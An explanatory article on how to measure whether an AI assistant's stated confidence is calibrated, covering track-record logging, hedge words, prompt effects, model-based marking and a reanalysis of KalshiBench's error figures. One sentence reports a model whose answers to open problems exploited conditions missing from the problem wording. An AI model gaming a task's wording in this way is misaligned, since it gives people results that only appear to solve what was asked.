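# Measuring whether an AI assistant's stated confidence is calibrated, and the limits of small samples

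## What does it mean for an assistant that says "80% confident" to be calibrated?

AI assistants can state their confidence in an answer as a number, such as "80% confident", or a word, such as "probably". Calibration is how closely these stated confidences match how often the answers are right. Weather forecasters have published probabilities of rain for decades, and much of the theory of how to judge such probabilities developed from work on weather forecasting. Calibration matters for assistants because people ask them about every subject and often cannot check the answers, so the stated confidence may be the only sign of which ones to doubt.

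Suppose a user asks what year the Suez Canal opened and how sure the assistant is. The assistant answers 1869, with 80% confidence. Researchers obtain such numbers in much the same way. For example, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) used a prompt that asks for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". The user looks up the date and finds that the answer is true, so the outcome is recorded as 1 (a false answer would be 0). The user still cannot tell whether 80% was a good confidence to give.

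### From one outcome to many

An assistant whose 80% claims are true 80% of the time would get this question right with probability 0.8, and a worse one, whose 80% claims are true only half the time, would do so with probability 0.5. The correct date therefore favours the better assistant by 0.8 to 0.5, or 1.6 to 1, which is very little evidence. If the assistant had answered 1859, the year in which digging began, the evidence would have favoured the worse assistant by 0.5 to 0.2, or 2.5 to 1. That is somewhat stronger evidence, but it wouldn't refute the 80% confidence, because a confidence of 80% allows for one error in five and a single outcome can refute only a confidence of 0% or 100%.

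We can judge whether the assistant is calibrated without comparing its 80% to a "true" probability. A claim about the Suez Canal's opening has no such probability, because the date has been fixed since 1869 and the uncertainty lies in the information the assistant has. We don't need a true probability for tomorrow's rain either. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid argued that one can judge forecasts against what happened without assuming that there is a true probability of rain on a given day.

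The difference between two confidence levels shows only over several claims. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) asks how a prediction of 0.6 differs from one of 0.9 when the event either happens or does not. The answer is that we expect about 60 of 100 events predicted at 0.6 to occur, and about 90 of 100 predicted at 0.9. We can't tell from these predictions which events will occur. The events need not be in the future, as long as whoever makes the prediction has no access to the outcome.

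Calibration is thus a property of a set of claims. An assistant is calibrated if, among the claims to which it gives confidence p, a share p are true:

P(outcome = 1 | confidence = p) = p, for every p that the assistant uses.

The vertical bar means "given that". For p = 0.8, the formula says that a claim picked at random from all those stated at 80% confidence has a probability of 0.8 of being true. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, use the same condition for the stated confidence of language models, the programs that assistants run on. The definition describes the long run, so the share of true claims in a short record can differ from p by chance alone.

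Calibration has to hold at each level of confidence separately. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) distinguishes this from a weaker condition, overall calibration, which requires only that the mean confidence match the hit rate (the share of claims that turned out true) over the whole record. Suppose an assistant gets 70% of its answers right and tosses a coin for each one, stating 90% confidence on heads and 50% on tails. Its mean confidence and hit rate are both about 70%, so it meets the weaker condition. But its claims are true about 70% of the time at both confidence levels, so it is calibrated at neither.

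A user can plan with calibrated numbers. Fifty claims at 80% contain about ten errors, and if each takes an hour to repair, the user can set aside about ten hours. By Höltgen's argument, this kind of planning works only if the errors all matter equally. If two of the fifty claims concern drug doses and the rest concern film titles, the expected total of ten errors is a poor guide to the likely harm. Estimating harm would require confidences that are calibrated among claims with the same stakes.

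### Three assistants that are right 70% of the time

Calibration leaves out much of what a user wants from a stated confidence. Three hypothetical assistants, named Flat, Split and High after the confidences they give, answer the same 100 questions and each get 70 right.

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Claims | True claims | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Split | 90% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
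| Split | 50% | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| High | 95% | 100 | 70 | 70% |

Flat is perfectly calibrated. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) use the same case, a model that always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, to show that knowing a model is calibrated does not let us predict which answers are right. Flat reports only its base rate, which is its hit rate over the whole record, regardless of confidence.

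Split is also calibrated, and it has resolution, which is how much hit rates differ between confidence levels. Here they differ by 40 percentage points. A user with time to check 50 of the 100 answers would check those at 50% and find 25 of the 30 errors. With Flat, the user can only pick 50 answers at random and would find 15 errors on average.

High is overconfident by 25 points and has no resolution. Someone who knew its record could turn High into Flat by subtracting 25 points from every stated confidence. No such correction could turn it into Split, because a constant 95% carries no information about which answers are wrong. Zhu and Ebert note that in weather forecasting, statistical correction can always repair calibration, which meteorologists call reliability, but cannot improve resolution.

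An assistant can also have resolution without calibration. If Split had stated 99% and 80% confidence for its two groups of answers, with the same hit rates of 90% and 50%, it would have lost its calibration but kept all its resolution. *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, counts a forecast system as having resolution whenever it separates one type of outcome from another, even if the forecasts are wrong.

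Calibration is different from accuracy. An assistant that is right 40% of the time and always states 40% confidence is calibrated, though few people would want to use it. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate model did not have the best score for its stated confidences.

### Calibrated over which claims?

Dawid compares two forecasters in a place where wet and dry days alternate. One gives a 50% chance of rain every day. The other knows the weather in advance and gives 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Both are calibrated over the year. But if we count only every second day, starting with a wet one, the first forecaster is poorly calibrated, because it rained on all of those days.

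Whether an assistant is calibrated depends on which set of claims is counted, called the reference class. Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims about law and 100 about arithmetic, all at 80% confidence, and 65 of the law claims and 95 of the arithmetic claims are true. Overall, 160 of the 200 claims are true, which is exactly 80%, but the assistant is overconfident by 15 points on law and underconfident by 15 points on arithmetic. A user who asks about law nine-tenths of the time and arithmetic the rest would see a hit rate of 0.9 × 65% + 0.1 × 95% = 68%, so the same assistant is overconfident for that user.

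In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that large language models were overconfident on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, but underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading questions.

An assistant that makes any mistakes cannot be calibrated within every possible group of claims. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024), a study of fairness in risk scores, points out that for any imperfect predictor, one can form a group that contains only the cases it got wrong. For example, if we group all the false claims that the assistant made with 80% confidence, the group's hit rate is zero, not 80%.

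That group is an unfair test because nobody could have picked it out before seeing the outcomes, and Dawid's account excludes it. A test may select cases only by information the forecaster had at the time, so it could select Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Under this rule the demand makes sense, and it is very strong. If two forecasters have the same information and both pass every such test, their probabilities must converge. But this result holds only in the limit of an infinite record, and the probabilities it singles out are typically impossible to compute.

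Even with fair groups, it is hard to say how likely a single claim is to be true. A question about the notice period for a Scottish tenancy belongs with questions about law, questions about Scotland and questions that have a number for an answer. The assistant's 80% claims may be true at a different rate in each of these groups, and its record does not settle which rate applies to the answer in front of the user. Hu traces this difficulty, called the reference class problem, back to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach. Narrowing the group does not solve it. In Dawid's example of the risk that a man named Sam will die within the year, each further fact about Sam shrinks the group of people who match him, until only Sam is left and there is nothing to count.

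Michael and colleagues avoid the problem in one of their tests, LifeEval, by choosing the reference class in advance. Each question gives only a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within, say, five years of the truth. Because the model has no other facts about the person, the researchers can compare that probability with the matching frequency in US government life tables, but few questions people ask an assistant have such a table.

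### Kinds of claim

A confidence can attach to different kinds of claim, and the same "80%" then refers to different things.

In the Suez example, the assistant had already answered when it gave its confidence, and the user could check the answer at once because the fact was settled. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, distinguishes this case from one in which the model, before answering, estimates how likely it is to get the question right. For Suez, the two requests would be "how likely is it that 1869 is right?" and "how likely are you to know when the canal opened?"

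An assistant's confidence in a future event can't be checked until the outcome is known. It is also easy to confuse with the assistant's confidence in its forecast as a whole. For example, an assistant might give a home win on Saturday 45%, a draw 30% and an away win 25%, and add that it is highly confident in this forecast. The 45% is the probability of a home win, and one can test such probabilities for calibration against the results of many matches. The added remark is a self-assessment of the whole forecast. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) collected both from several models. Higher self-assessments went with better forecasts, but they were not calibrated probabilities of being correct.

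When an assistant works as an agent on a task with many steps, its stated confidence may be about whether it will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after the work. Some agents predicted 77% success but succeeded 22% of the time. The outcome of such a task depends on the tools and effort that go into the attempt, and someone has to decide what counts as success. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, faced that decision when they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances on open problems in geometric analysis and then try to solve them. They set aside two problems because the model's answers exploited conditions missing from the wording. On the 87 problems they kept, the model's mean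 confidence was 62%, and it solved nine, about 10%. The solved problems tended to be those with higher confidences, so the estimates had some resolution despite their very poor calibration.

For an agent, it also matters whether the confidence covers the current step or the whole task. If a task needs ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, and one wrong step ruins the result, the chance of success is 0.95^10, or about 60%. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses eventual success as the target at every step, arguing that long tasks allow many valid routes and "the correct step" is often not well defined.

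### The stated number and the probabilities inside the model

The "80%" is generated text. A language model writes by computing probabilities for the next token, a word or a piece of one, and it produces the digits of a confidence in the same way as the rest of the reply. Those digits need not match the probability that the model gave to "1869". That probability depends on the preceding text, so there is no single internal figure for the stated confidence to match. Kim and Kang kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and measured the probability of the answer's tokens after different preceding texts. Averaged over five open models and four sets of questions, it was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that asked for a guess and a probability.

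Other work suggests an even weaker connection. In machine translation, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found no significant correlation between stated confidence and the model's internal uncertainty. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined the internal activity of three small open models. They could predict from it both how likely an answer was to be right and how confident the model would claim to be, but the two signals lay in almost unrelated directions.

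Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, and that users see only the text. Calibration of stated confidence is defined without reference to the model's internals, so anyone who has the stated numbers and can establish the outcomes can test it.

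## How is a track record of stated confidence built?

A track record is a list of stated confidences, each fixed before its outcome was known and later paired with it. A spreadsheet is enough to keep one. Most of the difficulty lies in decisions that come before any arithmetic, because a badly chosen claim or a vague rule for what counts as true can spoil a record in ways that later statistics can't repair. These five lines come from a hypothetical log:

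| Stated | Claim | Confidence | How and when to decide | Set-up | Topic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Nov | The Suez Canal opened in 1869 | 80% | Encyclopaedia, same day | A | History | 1 |
| 3 Nov | At least 1 mm of rain will fall in Leeds on 5 November | 70% | Nearest official weather station, 6 Nov | B | Weather | 0 |
| 4 Nov | Tenants in Scotland must normally give 28 days' notice | "probably" | Government guidance, same day | B | Law | 1 |
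| 4 Nov | Fifth word of chapter 7 of a named novel | none (refused) | Printed copy, same day | A | Books | no answer |
| 6 Nov | The council will approve the extension by 31 January | 60% | Council's planning register, 1 Feb | B | Planning | open |

The letters A and B stand for two set-ups. The user describes each set-up once, elsewhere in the log, listing the model and its version, the full prompt, and the tools the assistant could use. Two of the five lines have no 1 or 0 in the last column, but they stay in the log.

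### Claims, rules and dates

An assistant's answer often runs to several paragraphs, and the user has to extract a statement that can turn out true or false. "The extension should go through without much trouble" is too vague, because nobody could say whether an approval with conditions after two revisions makes it true. "The council will approve the extension by 31 January" is much better, though the user should still decide beforehand whether a conditional approval counts. Prepositions also matter. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses a language model to write forecasting questions from news articles, and its instructions distinguish "by" a month, which covers the whole period from the day of asking, from "in" a month, which covers only that month.

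The user then records the confidence before anyone knows the outcome. For a settled fact such as the Suez date, the user asks for the answer and the confidence together, before looking anything up. A user who looks first and then asks "how sure were you?" may reveal the result by asking. An assistant that can search the web may itself find the outcome of an event that has already happened. Limiting the search to older pages doesn't fully prevent this. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a date-restricted search that returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

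The log also needs the exact wording that told the assistant what its confidence number should mean. One clear prompt, from *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), asks for an integer based on "how likely your answer is to be correct". With a less clear prompt, the number can mean something else. In the Hugging Face forum thread *GlassBallAI*, louidev (2026) presented a hobby project that stored daily stock-price forecasts by Google's Gemini models before the outcomes were known. Forecasts with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 got the direction of the price right only about 28% of the time. Another forum member replied that the prompt seemed to define confidence as the amount of evidence rather than the probability of being right. louidev agreed and added a separate field for that probability.

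The same thread shows why the rule for deciding outcomes has to be in the log. The forum member tried to recompute the 28% from the public data, using the last closing price before each forecast as the starting price and the closing price on the target date as the end price. The direction was right in 55.5% of the 1,756 forecasts in that range. The member did not conclude that the 28% was wrong, because the dataset lacked a usable starting price and did not define the edges of the range. Many forecasts had a confidence of exactly 0.80, so the result depended on whether the range included that value.

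Even simple factual questions need a rule for which answers count as right. Kim and Kang first counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it, and then counted only exact matches. The stricter rule lowered accuracy by an average of 10.6 points across the 15 combinations of model and question set on which they tried both. The stated confidences stayed the same, so the overconfidence gap (mean stated confidence minus hit rate) would have risen by 10.6 points without any change in the models.

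### Set-up, topic and refusals

The log should include tools and context because they can change confidence without changing accuracy. In exploratory results from *The Civilization Framework* (2026), models with restricted means of checking facts stated a mean confidence of 45.5% and were right 32.5% of the time. When they saw an incorrect answer first, their mean confidence rose to 69.2% and their accuracy was 34.0%. A log of only questions and confidences would mix these two conditions, and its overconfidence gap would depend on how often each occurred. The log should also include the model version, for the same reason, and the topic, so that the user can check later whether calibration differs between, say, law and arithmetic.

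The record also needs an entry for each question the assistant refuses to answer. Suppose two assistants face the same 100 questions and state 80% confidence in every answer. The first answers them all and gets 70 right, so its overconfidence gap is 10 points. The second knows just as much but refuses ten of the questions it would have got wrong. It gets 70 of 90 right, or 78%, so its gap is only 2 points. The refusals may well have helped the user, but someone who sees only the 90 answers would conclude that the second assistant is much better at judging its own answers.

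*ConfidenceBench*, whose questions have four options, scores each refusal as a randomly chosen answer at 25% confidence. An open question has no natural chance level, so the simplest solution is to log the refusal without a confidence number and report the count of refusals beside the hit rate. Refusals don't always indicate low confidence. Most refusals in *ConfidenceBench* came from questions about specific words in well-known texts, and most of those refusals were over copyright.

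### What to do with "probably"

Many answers express confidence with a phrase instead of a number. One way to log these answers is to assign each phrase a probability beforehand, such as 70% for "probably" and 95% for "almost certainly". If the assistant then says "probably" 30 times and 21 of those claims are true, the hit rate is 70% and the phrase looks well calibrated. If "probably" had been assigned 80%, the same 30 claims would show overconfidence of 10 points, and at 60% they would show underconfidence of 10 points. A user who changes the assigned probabilities after seeing the outcomes can therefore make any phrase look calibrated.

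A fixed table tests whether the assistant's "probably" matches what a particular reader takes the word to mean, but it is less suited to comparing assistants. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025), several models assigned probabilities to such phrases. The models largely agreed on the order, with "almost certain" near the top, but gave the same phrase different probabilities, so a single table would hide real differences between them.

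The other way is to treat each phrase as a separate category and measure its hit rate. The user then learns, for example, that claims this assistant marked "probably" were right 70% of the time, whatever the word means to other people. Testing calibration then requires checking whether the next 30 uses of "probably" are also right about 70% of the time, because the earlier outcomes were used to calculate the 70% and can't also test it.

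Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, ran this kind of test on seven models and seven question sets. They measured each phrase's hit rate on one part of a question set and used that rate as the phrase's confidence on another part. On average, the measured values were off by 8 percentage points within the same question set and by 18 points on a different one. Numbers that the models stated directly were off by 17 points. A user who asks one kind of question might therefore do better with a measured "probably" than with the assistant's own percentages, but would have to measure it again for a new kind of question. In most of their analyses, Liu and colleagues left out phrases with fewer than ten uses because the hit rates of those phrases were too uncertain.

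Newer models show a similar pattern on a different measure. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) compared each phrase with how consistently a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, which they took as its internal confidence. Across 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the confidence value of a phrase was off by 8 to 16 points within one set of questions and by 12 to 29 points between sets. Much of the apparent stability in the order of the phrases came from counting sentences without any hedge as a category. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing that category lowered the average rank correlation between question sets from 0.86 to 0.39.

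An assistant can reuse a few confidence numbers, much as it reuses phrases. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 stated 95 most often, and 85% of its answers with that number were right. A user who logs the exact number rather than a range such as "90 to 100" can calculate a hit rate for "95", just as for "probably".

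### The request changes the number

An assistant's stated confidence also depends on how the user asks for it. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) found that the stated confidence for a question had a standard deviation of about 1 point when they reworded the instruction to answer it and kept only the answers with the same meaning. The standard deviation was about 9 points when they reworded the request for the confidence itself. These requests differed in the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100%), in whether they used the word "probability", "certainty" or "confidence", and in other details, but people would regard most of them as equivalent.

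Dai and Wang changed only the scale on which models stated their confidence. When they told models to use numbers from 60 to 100, the replies stayed clustered near the top. On that scale, 95 is 87.5% of the way from no confidence to certainty, while on a scale from 0 to 100 it is 95% of the way, so a model that says 95 out of habit expresses a different level of confidence on each scale. All the models separated their right answers from their wrong ones somewhat better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual scale from 0 to 100.

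Stated confidence can also depend more on how an answer is spelled than on whether it is correct, at least in small open models. Kim and Kang gave such models an answer and asked only for the probability that it was correct. On a set of trivia questions with several accepted spellings, switching from one correct form to another raised the stated confidence by 11 points. Across all their question sets, a correct answer received only about 6 points more than a plausible wrong one.

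A user should therefore choose one wording for the confidence request and keep it throughout the record. A new wording starts a new record, even if the model is the same. This limits published results too. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most benchmarks use a single prompt template, with the implicit assumption that phrasing makes no difference.

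### Which claims end up with an outcome

People tend to check the answers that look wrong, which alone can make a calibrated assistant appear badly overconfident. Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims at 80% confidence and 80 of them are true. The user has some sense of which claims are wrong, and checks 60% of the false ones but only 15% of the true ones. That gives 12 false claims and 12 true ones, so the recorded hit rate is 50%.

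A user who checks only claims that are easy to look up will get a record biased the other way, in the assistant's favor. Those claims are often about well-documented facts, which an assistant is more likely to get right.

The cleanest remedy is to choose claims to check at random, for example by rolling a die after each answer and checking only on a six. A user who also wants to check every suspicious answer can correct for the extra checks by weighting the random ones. Suppose 40 of 200 claims look doubtful. The user checks all 40 and finds 20 true, then checks a random 16 of the other 160 and finds 15 true. Each of those 16 counts as ten claims, so the estimated hit rate is (20 + 150) / 200 = 85%. Without the weights, it would be 35 / 56, or 63%.

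Choosing which claims to check by stated confidence alone does less harm. If the user checks every claim below 70% and a random tenth of the rest, the hit rate at each confidence level is still a fair estimate. Only figures for the whole record, such as the base rate, need weights to correct for the uneven checking.

Leaving out unresolved claims can bias the record in a subtler way. Suppose an assistant gives each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening by the end of December, and 30 of them do happen, 15 by the end of June. A user who counts only the settled claims at the end of June finds a hit rate of 100%, because the 15 events that have happened are settled, while the other 85 could still happen before the deadline. The user can avoid this by counting each claim only after its deadline has passed, even if the answer is known earlier.

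Published tests have the same problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset were about events that had resolved early. If a question has an answer before its deadline, often the only possible reason is that the event has already happened, so a forecaster who notices this can infer the answer without forecasting. The paper recommends using only questions for which evaluators could verify every possible answer at the time of the evaluation.

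Choosing the claims afterwards can bias the record even when all of them have outcomes. A user who searches old conversations for the assistant's confident claims will remember the embarrassing ones best. Researchers who use news reports to write questions about the past have a similar problem. A report may describe an incident so specific that nobody would have asked about it beforehand, so the set contains too many surprising events that happened and too few that didn't. A rule such as "the first factual answer of each day" determines which claims to include before anyone knows how they turn out.

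The log should also include failed attempts, for the same reason. The forum member who replied to louidev warned that missing forecasts may cluster by model, date or prompt length. If most of an assistant's missing replies fall on days when markets are turbulent, the remaining forecasts come mostly from days that were easier to predict.

### When another model marks the answers

Checking hundreds of answers by hand takes a long time, so researchers often have a second model decide which are right. Its mistakes can distort a record even if they have nothing to do with confidence. Take the assistant Split from the previous section, whose 90% claims are true 90% of the time and whose 50% claims are true 50% of the time. Suppose the marking model accepts 95% of right answers and, by mistake, 20% of wrong ones. The measured hit rates are then:

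- at 90% confidence: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 87.5%
- at 50% confidence: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 57.5%

Split is perfectly calibrated, but it now looks slightly overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 50%. The difference between its two hit rates has shrunk from 40 points to 30, so its resolution also looks lower than it is.

Someone who knows how often the marker accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones can recover the true accuracy. For the 50% claims, (0.575 − 0.2) / (0.95 − 0.2) = 0.5. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects for the marker's errors using a subset of answers that people have marked, and includes the uncertainty from that subset in the final margin of error. The correction has to fit the assistant being tested, because the marker may not make the same errors on every assistant. *Bias and Uncertainty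 in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying one shared correction to two models can make the worse one look better.

Errors related to confidence are worse, because they can create or hide a pattern. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), all the marking models tested, including GPT-4o, were biased against answers containing phrases that express a degree of confidence, most strongly when those phrases expressed uncertainty. With such a marker, right answers that contain "I'm not sure" lose credit, so the hit rate of low-confidence claims falls and the assistant seems to have more resolution than it has. A user can reduce this risk by removing words that express confidence or doubt before passing the answer to the marker.

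Length can have a similar effect. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that some automatic marking rules give higher marks to short answers, and that some measures of confidence, such as the total probability of the text, are also higher for short answers. Marks and confidence can then agree because of length rather than correctness. Language models used as markers were less affected by length than rules that count overlapping words. However, *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) lists length among the known biases of models that choose between two answers, along with the order of the answers and whether a related model wrote them.

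A model can still mark short factual answers reasonably well. Xia and colleagues compared GPT-4o's marks with those of two people on a sample of 200 answers. The two people agreed on 93% of the answers, and GPT-4o's marks matched theirs on 95% of those. A user could compare a model's marks with human marks on a few dozen answers before relying on it for the rest.

### KalshiBench: confidence in what?

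KalshiBench, a benchmark from December 2025, shows how much can depend on what the stated confidence refers to. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, put 300 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events, to five leading models of the time. All the questions closed after 1 October 2025, so the models could not have learned the outcomes in training. The benchmark avoids several of the biases above because the claims have clear rules and dates, and the exchange decides the outcomes.

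Each model had to reason, answer "yes" or "no", and then give a number from 0 to 100 for its "confidence that the answer is 'yes'". A model that assigns an event a 5% chance should therefore answer "no" and state 5. But the prompt ended with a reminder to be calibrated, explained there as getting about 70% of similar questions right when 70% confident. This treats confidence as the probability of being correct, so a model that followed it would answer "no" and state 95.

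GPT-5.2, which ran with extended reasoning, was much more likely stating its confidence in the answer it had given than the probability of "yes". It answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions, yet all but one of its numbers were in the upper half of the scale. If the numbers were probabilities of "yes", at least 230 of its "no" answers contradicted the number beside them.

The reported results treat the numbers as probabilities of "yes". Nel sorts them into bins, which are ranges of stated confidence, and gives an "accuracy" for each bin. Multiplying that accuracy by the number of claims in the bin gives the last column here:

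| GPT-5.2's number | Claims | Reported "accuracy" | Claims × "accuracy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1 | 0.0% | 0 |
| 50–60 | 42 | 42.9% | 18 |
| 60–70 | 50 | 48.0% | 24 |
| 70–80 | 41 | 48.8% | 20 |
| 80–90 | 62 | 38.7% | 24 |
| 90–100 | 104 | 33.7% | 35 |
| All | 300 | 40.3% | 121 |

The third column gives the share of questions in each bin that resolved "yes". Its weighted average is 40.3%, or 121 out of 300, and exactly 121 questions resolved "yes". If the column gave the share of right answers, its weighted average would equal the model's overall accuracy, which was 65.3%.

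This explains why the paper reports that GPT-5.2 was right on only 33.7% of the questions where it was more than 90% confident. A separate table of errors shows that 27.7% of the answers above 90% confidence were wrong, so about 72% were right. The model was still overconfident at that level, but much less than the 33.7% figure suggests.

The headline measure, expected calibration error (ECE), has the same problem. It averages the gaps between confidence and hit rate across bins, and GPT-5.2's was 0.395, the worst of the five models. The model's 300 stated confidences averaged 79.8%, and 40.3% of the events happened, so the reported ECE is the difference between the two, 39.5 points. This difference would be large for a model that mostly answers "no" and states its confidence in that answer, even if the model were perfectly calibrated.

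A better estimate comes from another table in the paper, which lists GPT-5.2's mean confidence as 80.1%. This matches the bins if each number below 50 is replaced by its complement, so that 3% for "yes" becomes 97% for "no". The mean is then the model's confidence in its own answers under either reading of the prompt, as long as each answer is consistent with its number. It exceeds the model's 65.3% accuracy by about 15 points. The ECE can't be smaller than this gap, and the error rates at high confidence suggest that it probably wouldn't be much larger, so most of the reported 0.395 would be an artefact.

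The same calculation is possible for all five models:

| Model | "Yes" answers | Numbers in the upper half | Mean confidence in the answer | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 points | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 points | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 81 | 222 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 points | 0.298 |
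| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 299 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 points | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 180 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 points | 0.297 |

Claude's numbers mostly fit the instruction, since it gave 123 numbers in the upper half of the scale and answered "yes" 109 times. The other four gave far more high numbers than "yes" answers, and Qwen and Kimi seem to have switched between the two meanings from one question to the next. The reported ECEs therefore compare a model that mostly followed the instruction with four that often didn't.

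This is an inference from summary tables. The individual replies would show whether it is right, because the reasoning before a "no" answer with a stated confidence of 95 should show which event the model thought was likely. If the inference is right, the Brier scores (the mean squared difference between stated confidence and outcome) also need recalculating, and the finding that four of the five models did worse than a constant forecast of the base rate needs rechecking.

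Nel also concludes that reasoning makes calibration worse, mainly because GPT-5.2 had the highest ECE despite its extended reasoning. On the corrected figures, GPT-5.2 no longer has the largest gap, though the three models Nel labels as reasoning models (GPT-5.2, Qwen and Kimi) are still more overconfident than the other two. But these models come from different companies and differ in much more than reasoning, and all five were prompted to reason before answering.

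Varying the amount of reasoning within one model is a better test. *ConfidenceBench* did this with GPT-5 on its 200 multiple-choice questions. The Brier score (lower is better) was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. More reasoning mostly helped there, and the KalshiBench tables aren't good evidence that it hurts.

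## Which measures show calibration and resolution in the record?

Once the claims in a log have outcomes, several measures can summarise the record, and they can disagree about which of two records is better. A record of twenty claims is small enough to compute them all by hand:

| Stated confidence | Claims | True claims | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
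| All (mean 75%) | 20 | 12 | 60% |

Twenty outcomes are too few to show that the assistant is overconfident, but the arithmetic is the same for a record of any length.

### The overconfidence gap and ECE

The overconfidence gap is the simplest measure:

gap = mean stated confidence − hit rate = 75% − 60% = 15 points

Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a gap of zero shows only overall calibration, which Dawid calls a minimal "sanity check". Suppose eight of the ten 60% claims had been true instead of five. The overall hit rate would be 15 out of 20, or 75%, and the gap would be zero. But the assistant would still be overconfident by 20 points at 90% and underconfident by 20 points at 60%.

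Expected calibration error (ECE) takes the absolute gap in each bin before averaging, so errors in different bins can't cancel:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of claims in the bin) × |mean confidence − hit rate|

For the original record, the ECE is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.7| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.5| = 0.15. It equals the overconfidence gap because the assistant is overconfident at both levels. For the altered record, with eight true claims at 60%, the gap is zero but the ECE is 0.20.

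Errors can still cancel within a bin, so the ECE depends on where the bins begin and end. If we put the whole altered record into one bin from 50% to 100%, its mean confidence and hit rate are both 75%, and the ECE falls from 0.20 to zero. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) quote a review's warning that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results". Choosing bins is easier when an assistant uses only a few confidence levels, because each level can have its own bin.

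ECE also says nothing about resolution. If the assistant had stated 60% for all twenty claims, its ECE would have been zero.

### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the hit rate against the stated confidence. The twenty-claim record gives two points, a 70% hit rate at 90% confidence and a 50% hit rate at 60% confidence. Both lie below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. Points above it would indicate underconfidence. Unlike a single number, the diagram shows where on the confidence scale the errors occur. It should also show how many claims each point represents, because a point based on two claims otherwise looks the same as one based on two hundred.

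If the stated confidences take many different values, the diagram needs bins and has the same weakness as ECE. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted the same 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three diagrams looked drastically different.

They propose choosing the bins from the data, assuming that hit rates should not fall as confidence rises. The method starts with a separate group for each stated confidence value. Wherever a group has a lower hit rate than the group just below it in confidence, the method merges the two and computes their joint hit rate. It repeats this until no reversals remain. The original record needs no merging because its hit rate rises from 50% to 70%. In the altered record, the hit rate falls from 80% to 70%, so the method merges all twenty claims into one group with a hit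 rate of 75%. The diagram then becomes a flat line, which correctly suggests that this assistant's claims are not true more often when its confidence is higher.

### The Brier score

The Brier score compares each confidence directly with its outcome, so it needs no bins:

Brier score = mean of (stated confidence − outcome)²

A true claim at 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. At 60%, a true claim adds 0.16 and a false one 0.36. The score for the record is

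(7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.36) / 20 = 5.1 / 20 = 0.255

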